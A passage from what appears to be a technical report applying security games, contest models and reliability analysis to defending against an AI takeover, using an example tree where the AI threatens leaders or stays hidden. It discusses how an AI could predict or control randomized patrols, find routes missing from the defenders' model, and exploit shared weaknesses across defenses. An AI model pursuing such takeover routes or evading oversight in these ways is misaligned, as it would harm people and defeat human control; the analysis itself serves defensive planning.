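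2. Cover target 4 until it is worth only 4 to the attacker, the same as target 3. Full coverage would lower its value by 15, from 10 to −5, so lowering it by 6 takes a coverage of 6/15 = 0.4.
3. Cover targets 4 and 3 together until both are worth 2, the same as target 2.
4. Cover targets 4, 3 and 2 until all three are worth 1, the same as target 1.
5. Divide the remaining coverage among all four so that they stay tied.

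| Attacker's best payoff | Target 4 | Target 3 | Target 2 | Target 1 | Guards used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.17 | 0 | 1.14 |
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 2.00 |

With fewer guards, the algorithm would stop before reaching target 1 and divide the remaining coverage among the targets already tied. It also stops if any target reaches full coverage, because the attacker's payoff there can't fall further.

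The result is optimal because guarding a target the attacker wouldn't choose is a waste. Once every guard is at one of the tied targets, adding coverage to one means taking it from another, and the attacker will attack the one that lost it.

The compact form of the problem makes these methods fast. There are about 1.7 × 10¹³ ways to assign 10 guards to 100 targets, but the defender only has to find 100 coverage probabilities. The best earlier method took almost five minutes on games with 20 targets and ran out of memory on larger ones. ORIGAMI solved a game with a million targets and 10,000 guards in an hour and a half.

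If any guard can go to any target, the defender can always draw up a random schedule that produces the chosen probabilities. This may be impossible if guards must follow fixed tours of several targets. For example, an air marshal who can cover only flights 1 and 2, or flights 2 and 3, can't cover flights 1 and 3 half the time each without covering flight 2 all the time.

### One team on stage C

In stage C of the example tree, the AI prevents an organized response by threatening its leaders (c1) or by staying hidden (c2). Suppose that without a defense c1 succeeds with probability 0.8 and c2 with probability 0.4, and that stages A and B always succeed. The defender has one team, which can fully close one route at a time. If the team covers c1 a fraction q of the time and c2 the rest of the time, the AI succeeds through c1 with probability 0.8(1 − q) and through c2 with probability 0.4q. These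 probabilities are equal when q = 2/3.

| Where the team goes | AI's chance through c1 | AI's chance through c2 | AI's best chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always c2 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Always c1 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| c1 or c2, by coin toss | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| c1 two-thirds of the time, c2 one-third | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Always b, closing it completely | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Randomizing cuts the AI's chance of success by a third compared with always covering c1, but only if the defender uses the right proportions. Choosing by coin toss is no better than always covering c1.

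Sending the team to b reduces the chance of takeover to zero. The team doesn't need to randomize, because the AI has no alternative to b. This depends on the team closing b completely. If it stops the AI at b only 80% of the time, always staying there leaves a 16% chance of takeover. Spending one day in six at c1 instead lowers that to about 13%, because the AI doesn't know which days c1 is closed.

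A stage with more routes is still harder to defend. If every route through a stage is certain to succeed when open, one team that rotates evenly over w routes leaves the AI a 1 − 1/w chance of getting through, which is 1/2 for two routes and 2/3 for three.

### Airports, air marshals and ports

Police at Los Angeles International Airport began using a security game in August 2007, according to Tambe, Jain and colleagues, *Game Theory for Security* (2012). Their system, ARMOR, sets when and where police put checkpoints on the inbound roads, and which of the airport's eight terminals bomb-sniffing dogs patrol. The US Federal Air Marshals Service followed in October 2009 with IRIS, which assigns marshals to international flights. The Coast Guard adopted PROTECT for its patrols in the port of Boston in April 2011 and later used it in New York.

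PROTECT has to plan whole patrols that start and end at the base, stay within a time limit such as four hours, and visit several areas of the port. Spending longer in an area gives the crew a better chance of stopping an attack there but leaves less time for other areas. A firm of risk analysts set the payoffs from estimates of economic damage, injuries and deaths. An and colleagues assumed that the game is zero-sum, so any loss to the defender is an equal gain to the attacker. They modeled an imperfectly rational attacker using quantal response, in which the attacker is more likely to choose better targets but may not choose the best one.

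The evaluation of PROTECT compared its schedules with earlier ones made by people. A team of mock attackers studied the patrols before and after PROTECT was introduced, and simulations tested how the system performed when there were errors in the payoffs, the attacker's observations, or the crews' execution of the plan. The U.S. Coast Guard reported that the tests in Boston eliminated the patterns in earlier schedules and increased patrols at high-value infrastructure.

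These evaluations measured the quality of the schedules, not the number of attacks they prevented. Terrorist attacks on any one port are too rare for a before-and-after comparison. Fare evasion is common enough to measure, and the Los Angeles sheriff's department tested a similar system on the city's trains by tracking the revenue it recovered. *Game Theory for Security* (Tambe and An, 2011) lists evaluation among the field's continuing challenges. *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (Kim, Choo and colleagues, 2026) cites cost-benefit studies for the claim that deployed security games have saved the US government more than $100 million. Such savings show that the method is useful to agencies with schedules to fill, but they are weak evidence of how it would perform against a superhuman attacker.

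### From single targets to whole plans

An AI attempting a takeover must get through every stage, so it chooses a plan rather than a single target. Tambe and colleagues describe a similar problem for the police in Mumbai after the 2008 terrorist attacks. The police choose which roads get checkpoints, and the attackers choose a path from a landing place on the coast to a target such as the airport. The numbers of possible paths and checkpoint arrangements both grow exponentially.

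Military planners call this network interdiction. One side blocks or slows some links in a network, and the other side then makes the best use of what remains. Some versions deal with projects rather than paths. In *Interdiction Games on Markovian PERT Networks* (2013), a defender tries to delay a project with many required tasks, such as a weapons program, and the other side can spend resources to speed tasks up again. When the required stages under an AND node proceed at the same time, slowing one of them delays the node's completion only if that stage then finishes last.

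In *Optimal Interdiction of Attack Plans* (2013), Letchford and Vorobeychik model an attacker who builds a plan from individual actions. Each action has a cost, conditions that must hold before the attacker can take it, and effects that may make other actions possible. The attacker chooses the plan that maximizes the value of the goals it achieves minus the cost of its actions. The defender moves first and chooses which actions to remove, considering both the cost of removing them and the damage from the plan the attacker will then choose.

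Listing every possible attack plan would take too long, so constraint generation adds plans only as they become relevant. In each round, the defender finds the best defense against the plans on the list, the attacker finds the best plan against that defense, and that plan joins the list. The process ends when the attacker can't improve on the plans already listed.

The example tree illustrates this, using the prices and attack costs from the earlier calculations. Suppose a takeover is worth 200 units to the AI, and the defender would pay any of the listed prices to prevent one.

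| Round | Defender's best response to the plans found so far | Price | AI's new plan | Cost to the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | close nothing | 0 | {a1, b, c1} | 70 |
| 2 | close c1 | 1 | {a1, b, c2} | 90 |
| 3 | close a1 | 2 | {a2, b, c1} | 80 |
| 4 | close a1 and c1 | 3 | {a2, b, c2} | 100 |
| 5 | close c1 and c2 | 3 | none | – |

The defender reaches the cheapest complete block after seeing four of the six minimal attacks. (In round 4, closing c1 and c2 would have cost the same and ended the search immediately.)

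Letchford and Vorobeychik tested the method on 20 problems from a planning competition, the largest with 490 possible attack actions and 27 goals. With a fast planning program in the attacker's role, most took between 10 and 100 seconds to solve, although the problem is PSPACE-complete, a class widely believed to be harder than NP-complete. A simpler method that blocked one goal at a time found defenses almost as good and used about a tenth of the memory on the larger problems.

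They also let the attacker retry failed actions. An action that costs 10 and works half the time then has an expected cost of 20, and the rest of the method stays the same. If outcomes are uncertain in more complicated ways, the program has to track every possible state of the attack, and it ran out of memory with more than 16 actions. *Near-Optimal Interdiction of Factored MDPs* (Panda and Vorobeychik, 2017) later introduced a more compact method that scales much better and gives close to optimal results. *Plan Interdiction Games* (Vorobeychik and Pritchard, 2018) applies the approach to software vulnerabilities and finds that patching relatively few of them can greatly reduce the risk.

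In Letchford and Vorobeychik's model, the defender can't randomize. They expected that randomizing would generally help but left it for future work because it was technically difficult. Their method therefore suits defenses that stay in place, such as a lock or a law, better than a team that can move between c1 and c2.

### Proposals for AI safety

Kim and colleagues propose using security games to divide scarce human attention during AI development. An auditor could randomly check training data, because some of the people who provide it may be trying to corrupt it. An evaluator could divide reviewers between areas such as medicine and coding, where failures differ in frequency and harm. A company could also use a game to decide which AI models to trust with which tasks.

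The attackers in the proposal are mainly people and institutions, though some versions use an imaginary attacker to represent the worst possible failure. The proposal doesn't model an AI that is trying to take over, and it includes no experiments. It raises problems that a takeover model would share: payoffs are hard to estimate, average error is a poor guide to rare disasters, and nobody has settled how to represent a multi-step vulnerability as a single target. Plan interdiction offers an answer to the last problem, but it requires much harder calculations.

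### If one loss is final

An airport can recover from a successful attack and change its patrols, but a takeover might be permanent. Permanence alone doesn't undermine the calculation for stage C, because if the only possible outcomes are takeover and no takeover, even the most cautious defender should choose the coverage with the lowest chance of takeover.

The finality of a takeover matters more when the AI can try again. A 27% chance of success per attempt becomes more than 95% over ten independent attempts. Randomized coverage of stage C is therefore a reasonable defense only if a failed attempt usually exposes the AI and prevents further attempts, or if the defender needs to hold out for just a short time. The defender also can't learn by trial and error, because a single loss is final. This rules out the methods Sinha and colleagues describe, which find the best coverage by playing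 repeatedly against an attacker with unknown preferences.

Attitudes to risk matter if there are more than two outcomes, such as takeovers that leave people with different amounts of freedom. *Stackelberg Games with Convex Risk Measures* (Sinha, 2026) studies games in which both players may be risk-averse. One of the paper's risk measures replaces the average payoff with −(1/θ) log E[exp(−θX)], where X is the uncertain payoff, E is the average over possible states of the world, and a larger θ means more caution. With θ = 5, an even chance of 0 or 1 is worth about 0.14 instead of 0.5. The model averages over the guards' random positions before applying this formula, so it doesn't penalize the defender for randomizing. In tests with data from a national park, more risk-averse attackers spread their attacks over more targets, and the defender had to move patrols in response.

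### If the payoffs are unknown

The coverage ORIGAMI finds depends entirely on the attacker's payoffs, but nobody knows what an AI would gain from each route or how much it would mind failing. An AI that expected its developer to replace it soon might have little to lose from a failed attempt.

Researchers handle this uncertainty in two main ways. In a robust version of the game, each unknown has a range of possible values, and the defender chooses the coverage with the best worst-case result. In a Bayesian version, which ARMOR uses, the defender assigns a probability to each of several attacker types and chooses the coverage with the best average result.

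The two can lead to opposite recommendations. Suppose the AI's chance of staying hidden through c2 is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.7, and the AI knows which but the defender doesn't. The average is still 0.4.

| Share of the time on c1 | Chance of takeover if c2 is 0.1 | If c2 is 0.7 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53% (robust) | 37.3% | 37.3% | 37.3% |
| 67% (treats c2 as 0.4) | 26.7% | 46.7% | 36.7% |
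| 89% (Bayesian) | 8.9% | 62.2% | 35.6% |

The Bayesian plan's average risk is less than 2 percentage points lower than the robust plan's, but it leaves a 62% chance of takeover if the AI is good at hiding. The less the defender trusts the equal probabilities, the stronger the case for the robust plan. Closing b completely works equally well against either type of AI.

Uncertainty about the attacker's preferences also makes ties dangerous. In the four-target example, every target is worth 0 to the attacker at the optimum, but the defender's expected loss is 0.5 if the attacker picks target 1 and 4.67 if it picks target 4. Guarding target 1 slightly less should make the attacker prefer it, but an attacker who slightly misjudges the payoffs, or accepts a slightly lower payoff to do more harm, may still pick target 4.

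Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026) prove in *Pure or Unstable* that this problem is typical of games with randomly drawn payoffs. With probability one, the best commitment either involves no randomizing or is unstable, meaning that another equally good reply for the attacker would leave the defender worse off. Security games have more structure than random ones, so the theorem doesn't automatically apply to them. The problem doesn't arise in zero-sum games, because replies that are equally good for the attacker are equally bad for the defender. The stage C calculation is zero-sum as long as both sides care only about the chance of takeover. If the defender also cares how the AI takes over, for instance because threats would kill people, the game is no longer zero-sum and the problem can arise.

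### If the AI can predict the schedule

Security games assume the attacker knows the coverage probabilities but not where the guards are at the moment of attack. Kim and colleagues defend the first assumption as cautious, since a policy that holds up against an observant attacker should also hold up against a less observant one. The second assumption is not cautious, because an AI with access to the defender's computers, phones or cameras might see where the guards are going.

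If the AI always knows where the team is, it uses c2 when the team is at c1, which is two-thirds of the time, and c1 otherwise. Its chance of success is 2/3 × 0.4 + 1/3 × 0.8 ≈ 0.53, which is worse for the defender than leaving the team at c1 permanently. Randomizing is better only if the AI has less than a one-half chance of learning the team's position in time. An AI that could control the random draw could send the team to c2 every day and succeed through c1 with probability 0.8, the same as if there were no defense.

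Sinha and colleagues warn that a defense strategy must itself be secure from attack. A defender could protect a random schedule by rolling dice away from any networked computer and telling the team where to go at the last moment. Letting people improvise the schedule is a poor substitute, because human schedulers are bad at being unpredictable, according to Tambe and colleagues. A team that stays at b has no schedule to keep secret, though the AI can still try to bribe or overpower it.

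## When attacker and defender both choose how hard to fight

In most security games the attacker chooses where to strike but not how much effort to use. An AI attempting a takeover could choose both. It might put a lot of effort into a well-guarded step or almost none into a neglected one, and the defender would have to expect that. Economists call this kind of fight a contest. Both sides put in effort they can't recover, and the chance of winning depends on how the two amounts compare.

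In *Protection of simple series and parallel systems with components of different values*, Bier, Nagaraj and Abhichandani (2005) combined game theory with reliability analysis and found that the best defense of a simple system depends on its structure, the cost-effectiveness of protection, and the attacker's goals and constraints. In their model, an attack's chance of success depends only on the defender's spending. In *Strategic Defense and Attack for Series and Parallel Reliability Systems*, Hausken (2007) argued that it should also depend on the attacker's spending.

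### How effort becomes a chance of winning

Let d be the defender's effort on a step and a the attacker's. In the standard ratio form, the defender holds the step with probability

dᵐ / (aᵐ + dᵐ).

The exponent m sets how much a difference in effort matters. If m is 1, the contest works like a lottery in which each unit of effort is one ticket, so an attacker who puts in 3 units against a defender's 1 loses 25% of the time. If m is 2, the same attacker loses only 10% of the time. If m is 0, each side wins half the time regardless of effort. As m grows without limit, the ratio form approaches the all-or-nothing form, in which the side that puts in more effort always wins.

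Hausken illustrates m with the two world wars. In the First World War, trenches and machine guns made it hard for either side to gain an advantage, so m was low. In the Second, aircraft, tanks and mechanized infantry let armies concentrate their firepower, which made superior force more decisive and m higher. Nobody has measured m for any step of an AI takeover.

In both forms, enough effort overcomes any finite defense, so neither covers a step the attacker cannot take at all. Contests therefore describe guards and monitoring better than they describe a step that requires a factory that doesn't exist.

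### The side that must win everything

The type of node determines what each side has to win. At an OR node, the defender must win on every route. Reliability engineers call this a series system, and economists call it a weakest-link network. At an AND node, the defender needs to win at only one stage, which makes it a parallel system or best-shot network. A result about one kind of node also applies to the other if the attacker and defender swap roles.

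Clark and Konrad (2007), in *Asymmetric Conflict*, study a fight on n fronts, using the ratio form with m = 1. Both sides choose their effort at the same time, so neither can observe the other's commitment first. Let V be what success is worth to the side that must win everything, and v what it is worth to the side that needs one win, both measured in units of effort. If V is at least (n − 1)v, each side spends equally on every front:

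- the side that must win everything spends vVⁿ⁺¹/(V + v)ⁿ⁺¹ on each
- the side that needs one win spends v²Vⁿ/(V + v)ⁿ⁺¹ on each

The side that must win every front then wins each one with probability V/(V + v), and wins all n with probability (V/(V + v))^n.

If V is less than (n − 1)v, the defender gives up and spends nothing on any route with probability 1 − V/((n − 1)v). When it does fight, its gains on average only cover what it spends. Clark and Konrad point out that even a defender with an advantage on every route sometimes gives up if there are enough routes. For example, a defender with V = 4v starts giving up when there are more than five.

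Suppose success is worth the same to both sides and each stage of the example tree is a separate contest. The defender holds stage B, which has one route, half the time. It holds both routes of stage C a quarter of the time. In stage A, which has three routes, it gives up half the time and holds the stage 15% of the time overall. If a takeover instead needed three stages with one route each, the AI would give up half the time and succeed 15% of the time overall.

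Hausken allows any m and lets each side's costs differ from step to step. In one of his examples, the defender has two routes to hold, and effort costs it half as much as it costs the attacker, relative to what each has at stake. With m = 1, the defender wins on each route with probability 2/3 but on both with probability only 4/9, so the attacker is more likely than not to get through despite the defender's twofold advantage. He also finds that the attacker can move its effort to whichever route is cheapest for it, while the defender can't abandon an expensive route without losing the stage. When the attacker must win every stage in a set, the defender can concentrate on the stage that is cheapest for it to defend, while the attacker can't skip an expensive one.

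Some of these results need correcting. Where Hausken's formulas gave one side a negative payoff, he concluded that this side would give up for certain and the other would win with almost no effort. Kovenock and Roberson (2012), in a comment on *Strategic Defense and Attack for Series and Parallel Reliability Systems*, showed that this can't be an equilibrium. If the AI spends almost nothing because it expects no resistance, a defender can beat it by spending slightly more. Giving up must therefore be unpredictable, as in Clark and Konrad's solution. When the two sides have the same costs relative to their stakes, Hausken's formulas can hold only if the values of m across all the contests add up to 2 or less, which rules out three or more routes when each m is 1.

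### When the higher spender always wins

In the all-or-nothing form, either side can beat a predictable amount of effort by exerting slightly more, so both have to randomize. Kovenock and Roberson (2017), in *The Optimal Defense of Networks of Targets*, solve this version for networks that combine both kinds of structure.

In the simplest case, one side must win all n contests and the other needs to win only one. The side that needs one win fights in at most one contest, chosen at random, because its opponent raises and lowers effort in all the contests together. If the strongest attack fails against such a defense, a weaker attack elsewhere would fail too, so a second attack would take more effort without raising the chance of success.

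| | Ratio form, m = 1 | All-or-nothing form |
|---|---|---|
| The side that must win all n contests sometimes gives up if | V < (n − 1)v | V < nv |
| Its chance of giving up is then | 1 − V/((n − 1)v) | 1 − V/(nv) |
| The side that needs one win sometimes stays out if | never | V > nv |

When the stakes are equal, a defender facing three alternative routes gives up two-thirds of the time under the all-or-nothing form and half the time under the ratio form. The same figures apply to an AI that must get through three stages with one route each.

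For the whole example tree, the defender needs to hold one stage, and holding a stage means winning on every route through it. In Kovenock and Roberson's solution a stage of width w then counts as 1/w of a single-route stage. The example tree has 1/3 + 1 + 1/2 = 11/6. The AI's strength is

α = V / (v × 11/6),

where V is the AI's stake and v the defender's. If α is below 1, the AI gives up with probability 1 − α. If α is above 1, the defender stays out with probability 1 − 1/α. When both sides fight, each wins half the time.

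With equal stakes α is 6/11, so the AI gives up 45% of the time and takes over 27% of the time. The defender protects only one stage at a time, covering every route through it. It picks B with probability 6/11, C with 3/11 and A with 2/11, which favors the narrow stages. This works only if the AI can't see which stage the defender has picked. Kovenock and Roberson (2015) find the same pattern in a game about disconnecting a network, where the attacker strikes a single minimal set of nodes, chosen at random. In a takeover tree, the equivalent is for the defender to fund one blocking set at a time.

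The formula also gives different results for two trees that look alike. If a takeover needs ten stages with five routes each, the widths add up to 10/5 = 2, and with equal stakes the AI succeeds 25% of the time. If the AI instead has ten separate plans with five steps each, the sum is again 2, but the AI succeeds 75% of the time because the defender has to stop all ten plans. Longer plans help the defender, and Hausken (2008), in *Strategic defense and attack for reliability systems*, finds that for any finite number of plans, the defender does best when each plan has an unlimited number of required steps.

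### A laboratory test

Kovenock, Roberson and Sheremeta (2018), in *The attack and defense of weakest-link networks*, tested the lottery form (m = 1) and the all-or-nothing form on 96 undergraduates at Purdue University. Each student played only one form. In each round, an attacker and a defender competed over four targets. The defender earned 200 tokens for holding all four, and the attacker earned 40 or 80 for winning at least one. Both lost whatever they spent. Students played 20 rounds with each attacker prize, facing a new random opponent each round and switching roles halfway through each set of 20.

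The next table compares the results with the predictions that follow from the formulas above.

| Form | Attacker's prize | Attacker wins: predicted | Attacker wins: observed | Attacks on at most one target: predicted | Attacks on at most one target: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 40 | 52% | 51% | 0% | 54% |
| Lottery | 80 | 74% | 68% | 0% | 51% |
| All-or-nothing | 40 | 40% | 33% | 100% | 89% |
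| All-or-nothing | 80 | 69% | 68% | 100% | 81% |

The attackers' choices under the lottery form differed most from the theory, which predicts that they attack all four targets every time. They did so in only 24% of rounds with the smaller prize and 32% with the larger. Kovenock and colleagues suspect that people find it natural to concentrate on one target when one win is enough. Doing so seems to have lowered their earnings. With the smaller prize, those who attacked one target earned an average of 3.8 tokens and those who attacked all four earned 6.7, excluding attackers who spent more than twice the predicted amount. The difference almost disappears when these heavy spenders are included.

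Defenders came closer to the theory. With the larger prize under the all-or-nothing form, they were predicted to defend nothing in 37.5% of rounds and all four targets in the rest. They defended nothing in 30% of rounds and all four targets in 62%. Under the lottery form with the same prize, they defended nothing in 12% of rounds, against a prediction of 17%. But their spending on each target varied widely where the theory predicted a fixed amount, and under the lottery form both sides spent 21% to 47% more than predicted.

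The experiment supports the prediction that defenders with many routes to protect sometimes give up. It is weaker evidence about how an AI would attack, because an AI might not share the students' habit of attacking one target when attacking several would be the better strategy.

### If the AI's effort is far cheaper

People who expect a superintelligence to win usually assume that it could do much more with the same resources. In these models, an attacker that needs a tenth of the resources for the same effort behaves like one that values success ten times as highly. The calculation below gives each side the same fixed budget, because humanity would have little reason to save money by giving up. Each unit the AI spends has the same effect as k units spent by the defender.

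With m = 1, both sides do best to divide their budgets equally among n required stages that have one route each. The AI wins each stage with probability k/(k + 1), and its chance of takeover is

(k/(k + 1))ⁿ.

Clark and Konrad's model gives the same chance when the sides have equal stakes and choose how much to spend, provided k is at least n − 1.

| AI's advantage | One required stage | Three required stages | Ten required stages | One stage with three routes |
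|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (k = 1) | 50% | 12.5% | 0.1% | 87.5% |
| Tenfold | 90.9% | 75.1% | 38.6% | 99.9% |
| Hundredfold | 99.0% | 97.1% | 90.5% | 99.9999% |

Requiring the AI to win three stages instead of one lowers its chance of success by 37.5 percentage points when the two sides are equally effective. The reduction is only about 16 points if the AI is ten times as effective as the defender, and about 2 points if it is a hundred times as effective. The defender's chance of success still almost triples in both cases, from 9% to 25% and from 1% to 3%, but these gains are small because the starting chances are so low.

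Adding required stages can offset the AI's advantage, but the number needed grows nearly in proportion to that advantage. Keeping the AI's chance of success below half takes 8 required stages if its advantage is tenfold and 70 if it is hundredfold. If the AI can choose how much effort to put in and has the same stake as the defender, it starts giving up only when there are more than 11 stages at a tenfold advantage, or more than 101 at a hundredfold advantage. A realistic takeover tree is unlikely to have 101 separate required stages.

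Alternative routes make the defender's position much worse. If a stage has three routes, the defender holds it about once in 1,300 attempts when the attacker has a tenfold advantage, and about once in a million when the advantage is a hundredfold.

These figures depend on m. If m is 1/2, so that extra effort matters less, the AI's chance of passing three required stages is 44% with a tenfold advantage and 75% with a hundredfold one. Under the all-or-nothing form, with equal stakes and each side choosing its own spending, the chances are 85% and 98.5%. For the full example tree, that form gives 91% and 99%, and the defender stays out 82% and 98% of the time. A defender might therefore gain more by changing a step so that extra effort helps the AI little than by spending more on a contest it will probably lose.

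The calculation also changes the advice about concentrating the defense. The min-cut theorem supports putting the whole budget on the narrowest stage, but it models an attacker who can't respond by trying harder there. Suppose there are three single-route stages, the AI has a tenfold advantage, and the defender puts everything on one stage. If the AI notices, it can put nearly all its effort there too, because almost any effort gets it through the two undefended stages. Its chance of takeover rises from 75% to 91%, the same as if there were only one required stage.

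An equal division is best only if the AI has the same advantage everywhere. In *Optimal Resource Allocation for Security in Reliability Systems*, Azaiez and Bier (2004) model defenses that raise the attacker's costs, but note that some attacks, such as those on computers, may cost the attacker practically nothing. They suggest modeling defenses against such attacks as lowering the chance of success instead. An AI might have a much smaller advantage in physical steps than in attacks on computers.

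Suppose the AI must get through three stages, each with one route, and has a hundredfold advantage at two of them but none at the third. With m = 1 and equal fixed budgets, its chance of takeover is 100/101 × 100/101 × 1/2, or 49%, and both sides put about 96% of their budgets into the stage where they are evenly matched. If the AI had the hundredfold advantage at all three stages, its chance would be 97%.

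## How errors in the tree and shared failures change the best allocation

Under the min-cut theorem, the defender spends the whole budget on b because b is the only route through stage B in the tree. But the people who drew the tree may have missed a second route. An AI that finds one meets no defense at that stage, however much the defender has spent on b.

### Hedging against a missing route

Take the budget of 6 again, with x units on a step lowering its chance of success to exp(−x). Suppose there is a 5% chance that stage B has a second route, which is undefended and certain to work. The defender can't spend anything on this route without knowing what it is, so only its probability, ε = 0.05, enters the calculation. (If the AI can try again after a failure, ε should be the chance that it finds such a route at any time while the defense has to last.)

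Spending everything on b leaves the AI a chance of 0.95 × exp(−6) + 0.05, or about 0.052. Nearly all of that comes from the missing route, so even an unlimited budget for b would only lower it to 0.050. Spending everything on C, with 3 units each on c1 and c2, leaves exp(−3), also about 0.050, whether or not B has a missing route.

A mixture does much better. With x units on b and the other 6 − x on C, the AI's chance of takeover is

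exp(−(6 − x)/2) × [(1 − ε) exp(−x) + ε] = exp(−3) × [(1 − ε) exp(−x/2) + ε exp(x/2)].

As x rises, the first term in the last bracket falls and the second grows. Setting the derivative to zero makes the two terms equal, which gives

x = ln((1 − ε)/ε).

For ε = 0.05 this is ln 19, or about 2.94. The remaining 3.06 units go to C, and the AI's chance of success falls to about 0.022, less than half its value under either pure strategy. Stage A gets nothing, because spending there lowers that chance less than spending on the narrower stage C.

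| Chance of a missing route in B | Units on b | Units on C | AI's chance of takeover | AI's chance if all 6 go on b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 6 | 0 | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 1% | 4.60 | 1.40 | 1.0% | 1.2% |
| 5% | 2.94 | 3.06 | 2.2% | 5.2% |
| 10% | 2.20 | 3.80 | 3.0% | 10.2% |
| 20% | 1.39 | 4.61 | 4.0% | 20.2% |
| 50% | 0 | 6 | 5.0% | 50.1% |

With a budget of 6, putting everything on b is best only if the chance of a missing route is below about 0.25%. Few people could be that sure they had listed every way to gain physical production capacity.

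The formula for x doesn't include the budget. At ε = 0.05, a defender with less than 2.94 units should spend them all on b, and one with more should spend 2.94 on b and the rest on C. With 12 units, this split leaves a risk of 0.1%, while spending all 12 on b leaves 5%.

Stages A and C could have missing routes too. If each of the three stages independently has a 5% chance of a missing route, the best division is about 3.3 units on b and 2.7 on C, which leaves a risk of 2.5%. Stage A becomes worth funding once the budget exceeds about 8.5 units. A possible missing route limits how far spending can lower the odds at a stage, so each additional unit lowers those odds by a smaller proportion, even though returns on the known route are exponential.

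Under 1/(1 + x), the defender already spreads the money, so doubt about the tree changes the best allocation little. A 5% chance of a missing route in B raises the risk under the 1, 3, 2 division from 9.4% to 10.8%. Reoptimizing shifts less than half a unit away from b and lowers the risk only to 10.7%.

The hedge fails if the errors in B and C occur together. Suppose one oversight, such as underestimating what the AI can do with robots, left routes through both stages out of the tree. Stage C then gives no protection when B fails. The best hedge is now to defend the wide stage A, with about 3.6 units on b and 2.4 on A, and the risk is 3.4% instead of 2.2%.

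### Choosing without a probability

The 5% is invented, and a defender may have no good way to estimate the real figure. Sinha and colleagues mention two methods, maximin robustness and minimax regret, that handle uncertain values in security games without probabilities. To apply either method to a tree, the defender starts with a list of candidate trees.

Under maximin, the defender chooses the budget whose worst result across the candidate trees is best. If the only doubt is about stage B, the tree that includes the missing route is never safer than the tree that omits it, so the defender plans only for the tree that includes it and puts all 6 units on C. This allocation is the same whether the missing route is likely or barely credible.

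An allocation's regret is the extra risk it leaves compared with the best allocation for the true tree. Under minimax regret, the defender minimizes the larger of the regrets in the two cases. The lowest possible risk is 0.25% if the tree is right (all on b) and 5.0% if B has a missing route (all on C). Spending 0.92 on b and 5.08 on C makes both regrets equal, at 2.9 percentage points. If the defender measures regret as a ratio instead, the best allocation is 3 on each, which never leaves more than 4.5 times the lowest possible risk.

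| Rule | Units on b | Units on C | Risk if the tree is right | Risk if B has a missing route | Average if the chance of that is 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust the tree | 6 | 0 | 0.25% | 100% | 5.2% |
| Lowest average risk | 2.94 | 3.06 | 1.1% | 21.7% | 2.2% |
| Minimax regret, as a ratio | 3 | 3 | 1.1% | 22.3% | 2.2% |
| Minimax regret, as a difference | 0.92 | 5.08 | 3.1% | 7.9% | 3.4% |
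| Maximin | 0 | 6 | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |

The second and third rows nearly match only because the figure happens to be 5%. At 1%, the allocation with the lowest average risk would put 4.6 units on b, while the minimax regret allocation would still put 3 there.

Maximin leads to a more balanced allocation when the candidate trees differ in where the mistake is. Suppose at most one of the three stages has a missing route, and it could be any of them.

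| Allocation | No missing route | Missing in A | Missing in B | Missing in C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 on b | 0.25% | 0.25% | 100% | 0.25% |
| 6 on C | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 100% |
| 2 on b, 4 on C | 1.8% | 1.8% | 13.5% | 13.5% |
| 1 on each of the six steps | 5.0% | 13.5% | 13.5% | 13.5% |

No split of a budget of 6 can guarantee a risk below 13.5% across all four trees. The last two rows both keep the risk at or below that level, but spending 2 on b and 4 on C is better because its risk is lower in the first two trees and no higher in the others. Defending two stages is enough to survive one error, so spreading the budget over all three wastes some of it.

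The result depends on which trees the defender considers. If the list includes a tree with a missing route in every stage, the worst case is certain takeover under any budget, so all allocations are equally good under maximin.

Enough uncertainty can also lead a defender to buy nothing. In Böhme and Moore's *The Iterated Weakest Link* (2010), a firm faces 25 possible attacks, and an attacker who knows their true costs uses the cheapest. The firm has only estimates of those costs. In the paper's main example, a firm that has to buy all its defenses at once buys 11 if its estimates are exact and 12 if they are somewhat uncertain. If they are very uncertain, it buys none, because it can't tell which attacks to guard against. Each successful attack costs the firm $25,000 on an asset worth $1 million, so accepting the losses can make sense. A defender trying to prevent an AI takeover would have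 reason to keep spending at levels of uncertainty where the firm stops.

### Defenses that fail together

Multiplying the AI's chances at each stage assumes that getting past one defense doesn't make the next easier to get past. In equipment, this assumption fails when one cause disables several parts, as when a bad maintenance procedure leaves two backup valves stuck. Reliability engineers call this a common-cause failure and have a standard correction for it.

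The simplest model uses a single number, the beta factor (β), which is the share of a part's failures that come from a cause it shares with the others. If each of two layers fails with a small probability p, both fail with probability of about

βp + ((1 − β)p)².

The first term covers the shared cause and the second covers separate failures that happen to coincide. With p = 0.05 and fully independent layers, both fail with probability 0.0025. If 10% of failures are shared, the figure is 0.005 + 0.045², or about 0.007, nearly three times as high. A third identical layer would lower this only to 0.0051, because no number of layers removes the 0.005. (More elaborate models allow a shared cause to disable some of the layers and not others.)

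A less reliable second layer can add more protection than a more reliable one if it fails for different reasons than the first. Suppose the second layer fails 10% of the time, twice as often as the first, but shares no causes of failure with it. Both then fail with probability 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005, below the 0.007 for two matching layers.

In practice, engineers have tended to set β too low. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations. They recommended values of 11% to 20%, compared with 5% to 7% in a 2013 industry handbook. The highest value was for fire dampers, where shared causes were involved in 23 of the 44 dangerous failures that went undetected until a test or an emergency. The installations differed widely, and some had no shared failures for certain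 kinds of equipment.

These figures are for similar parts in the same plant, so defenses as different as a bank's payment checks and a factory's locks might share fewer causes of failure. But an AI would search for a cause that disables every defense, which nothing in an oil installation does to the valves, and if it found one, it would use it every time. A defender therefore needs to know whether the defenses share a weakness that the AI could find, and past failure rates are little help in judging that.

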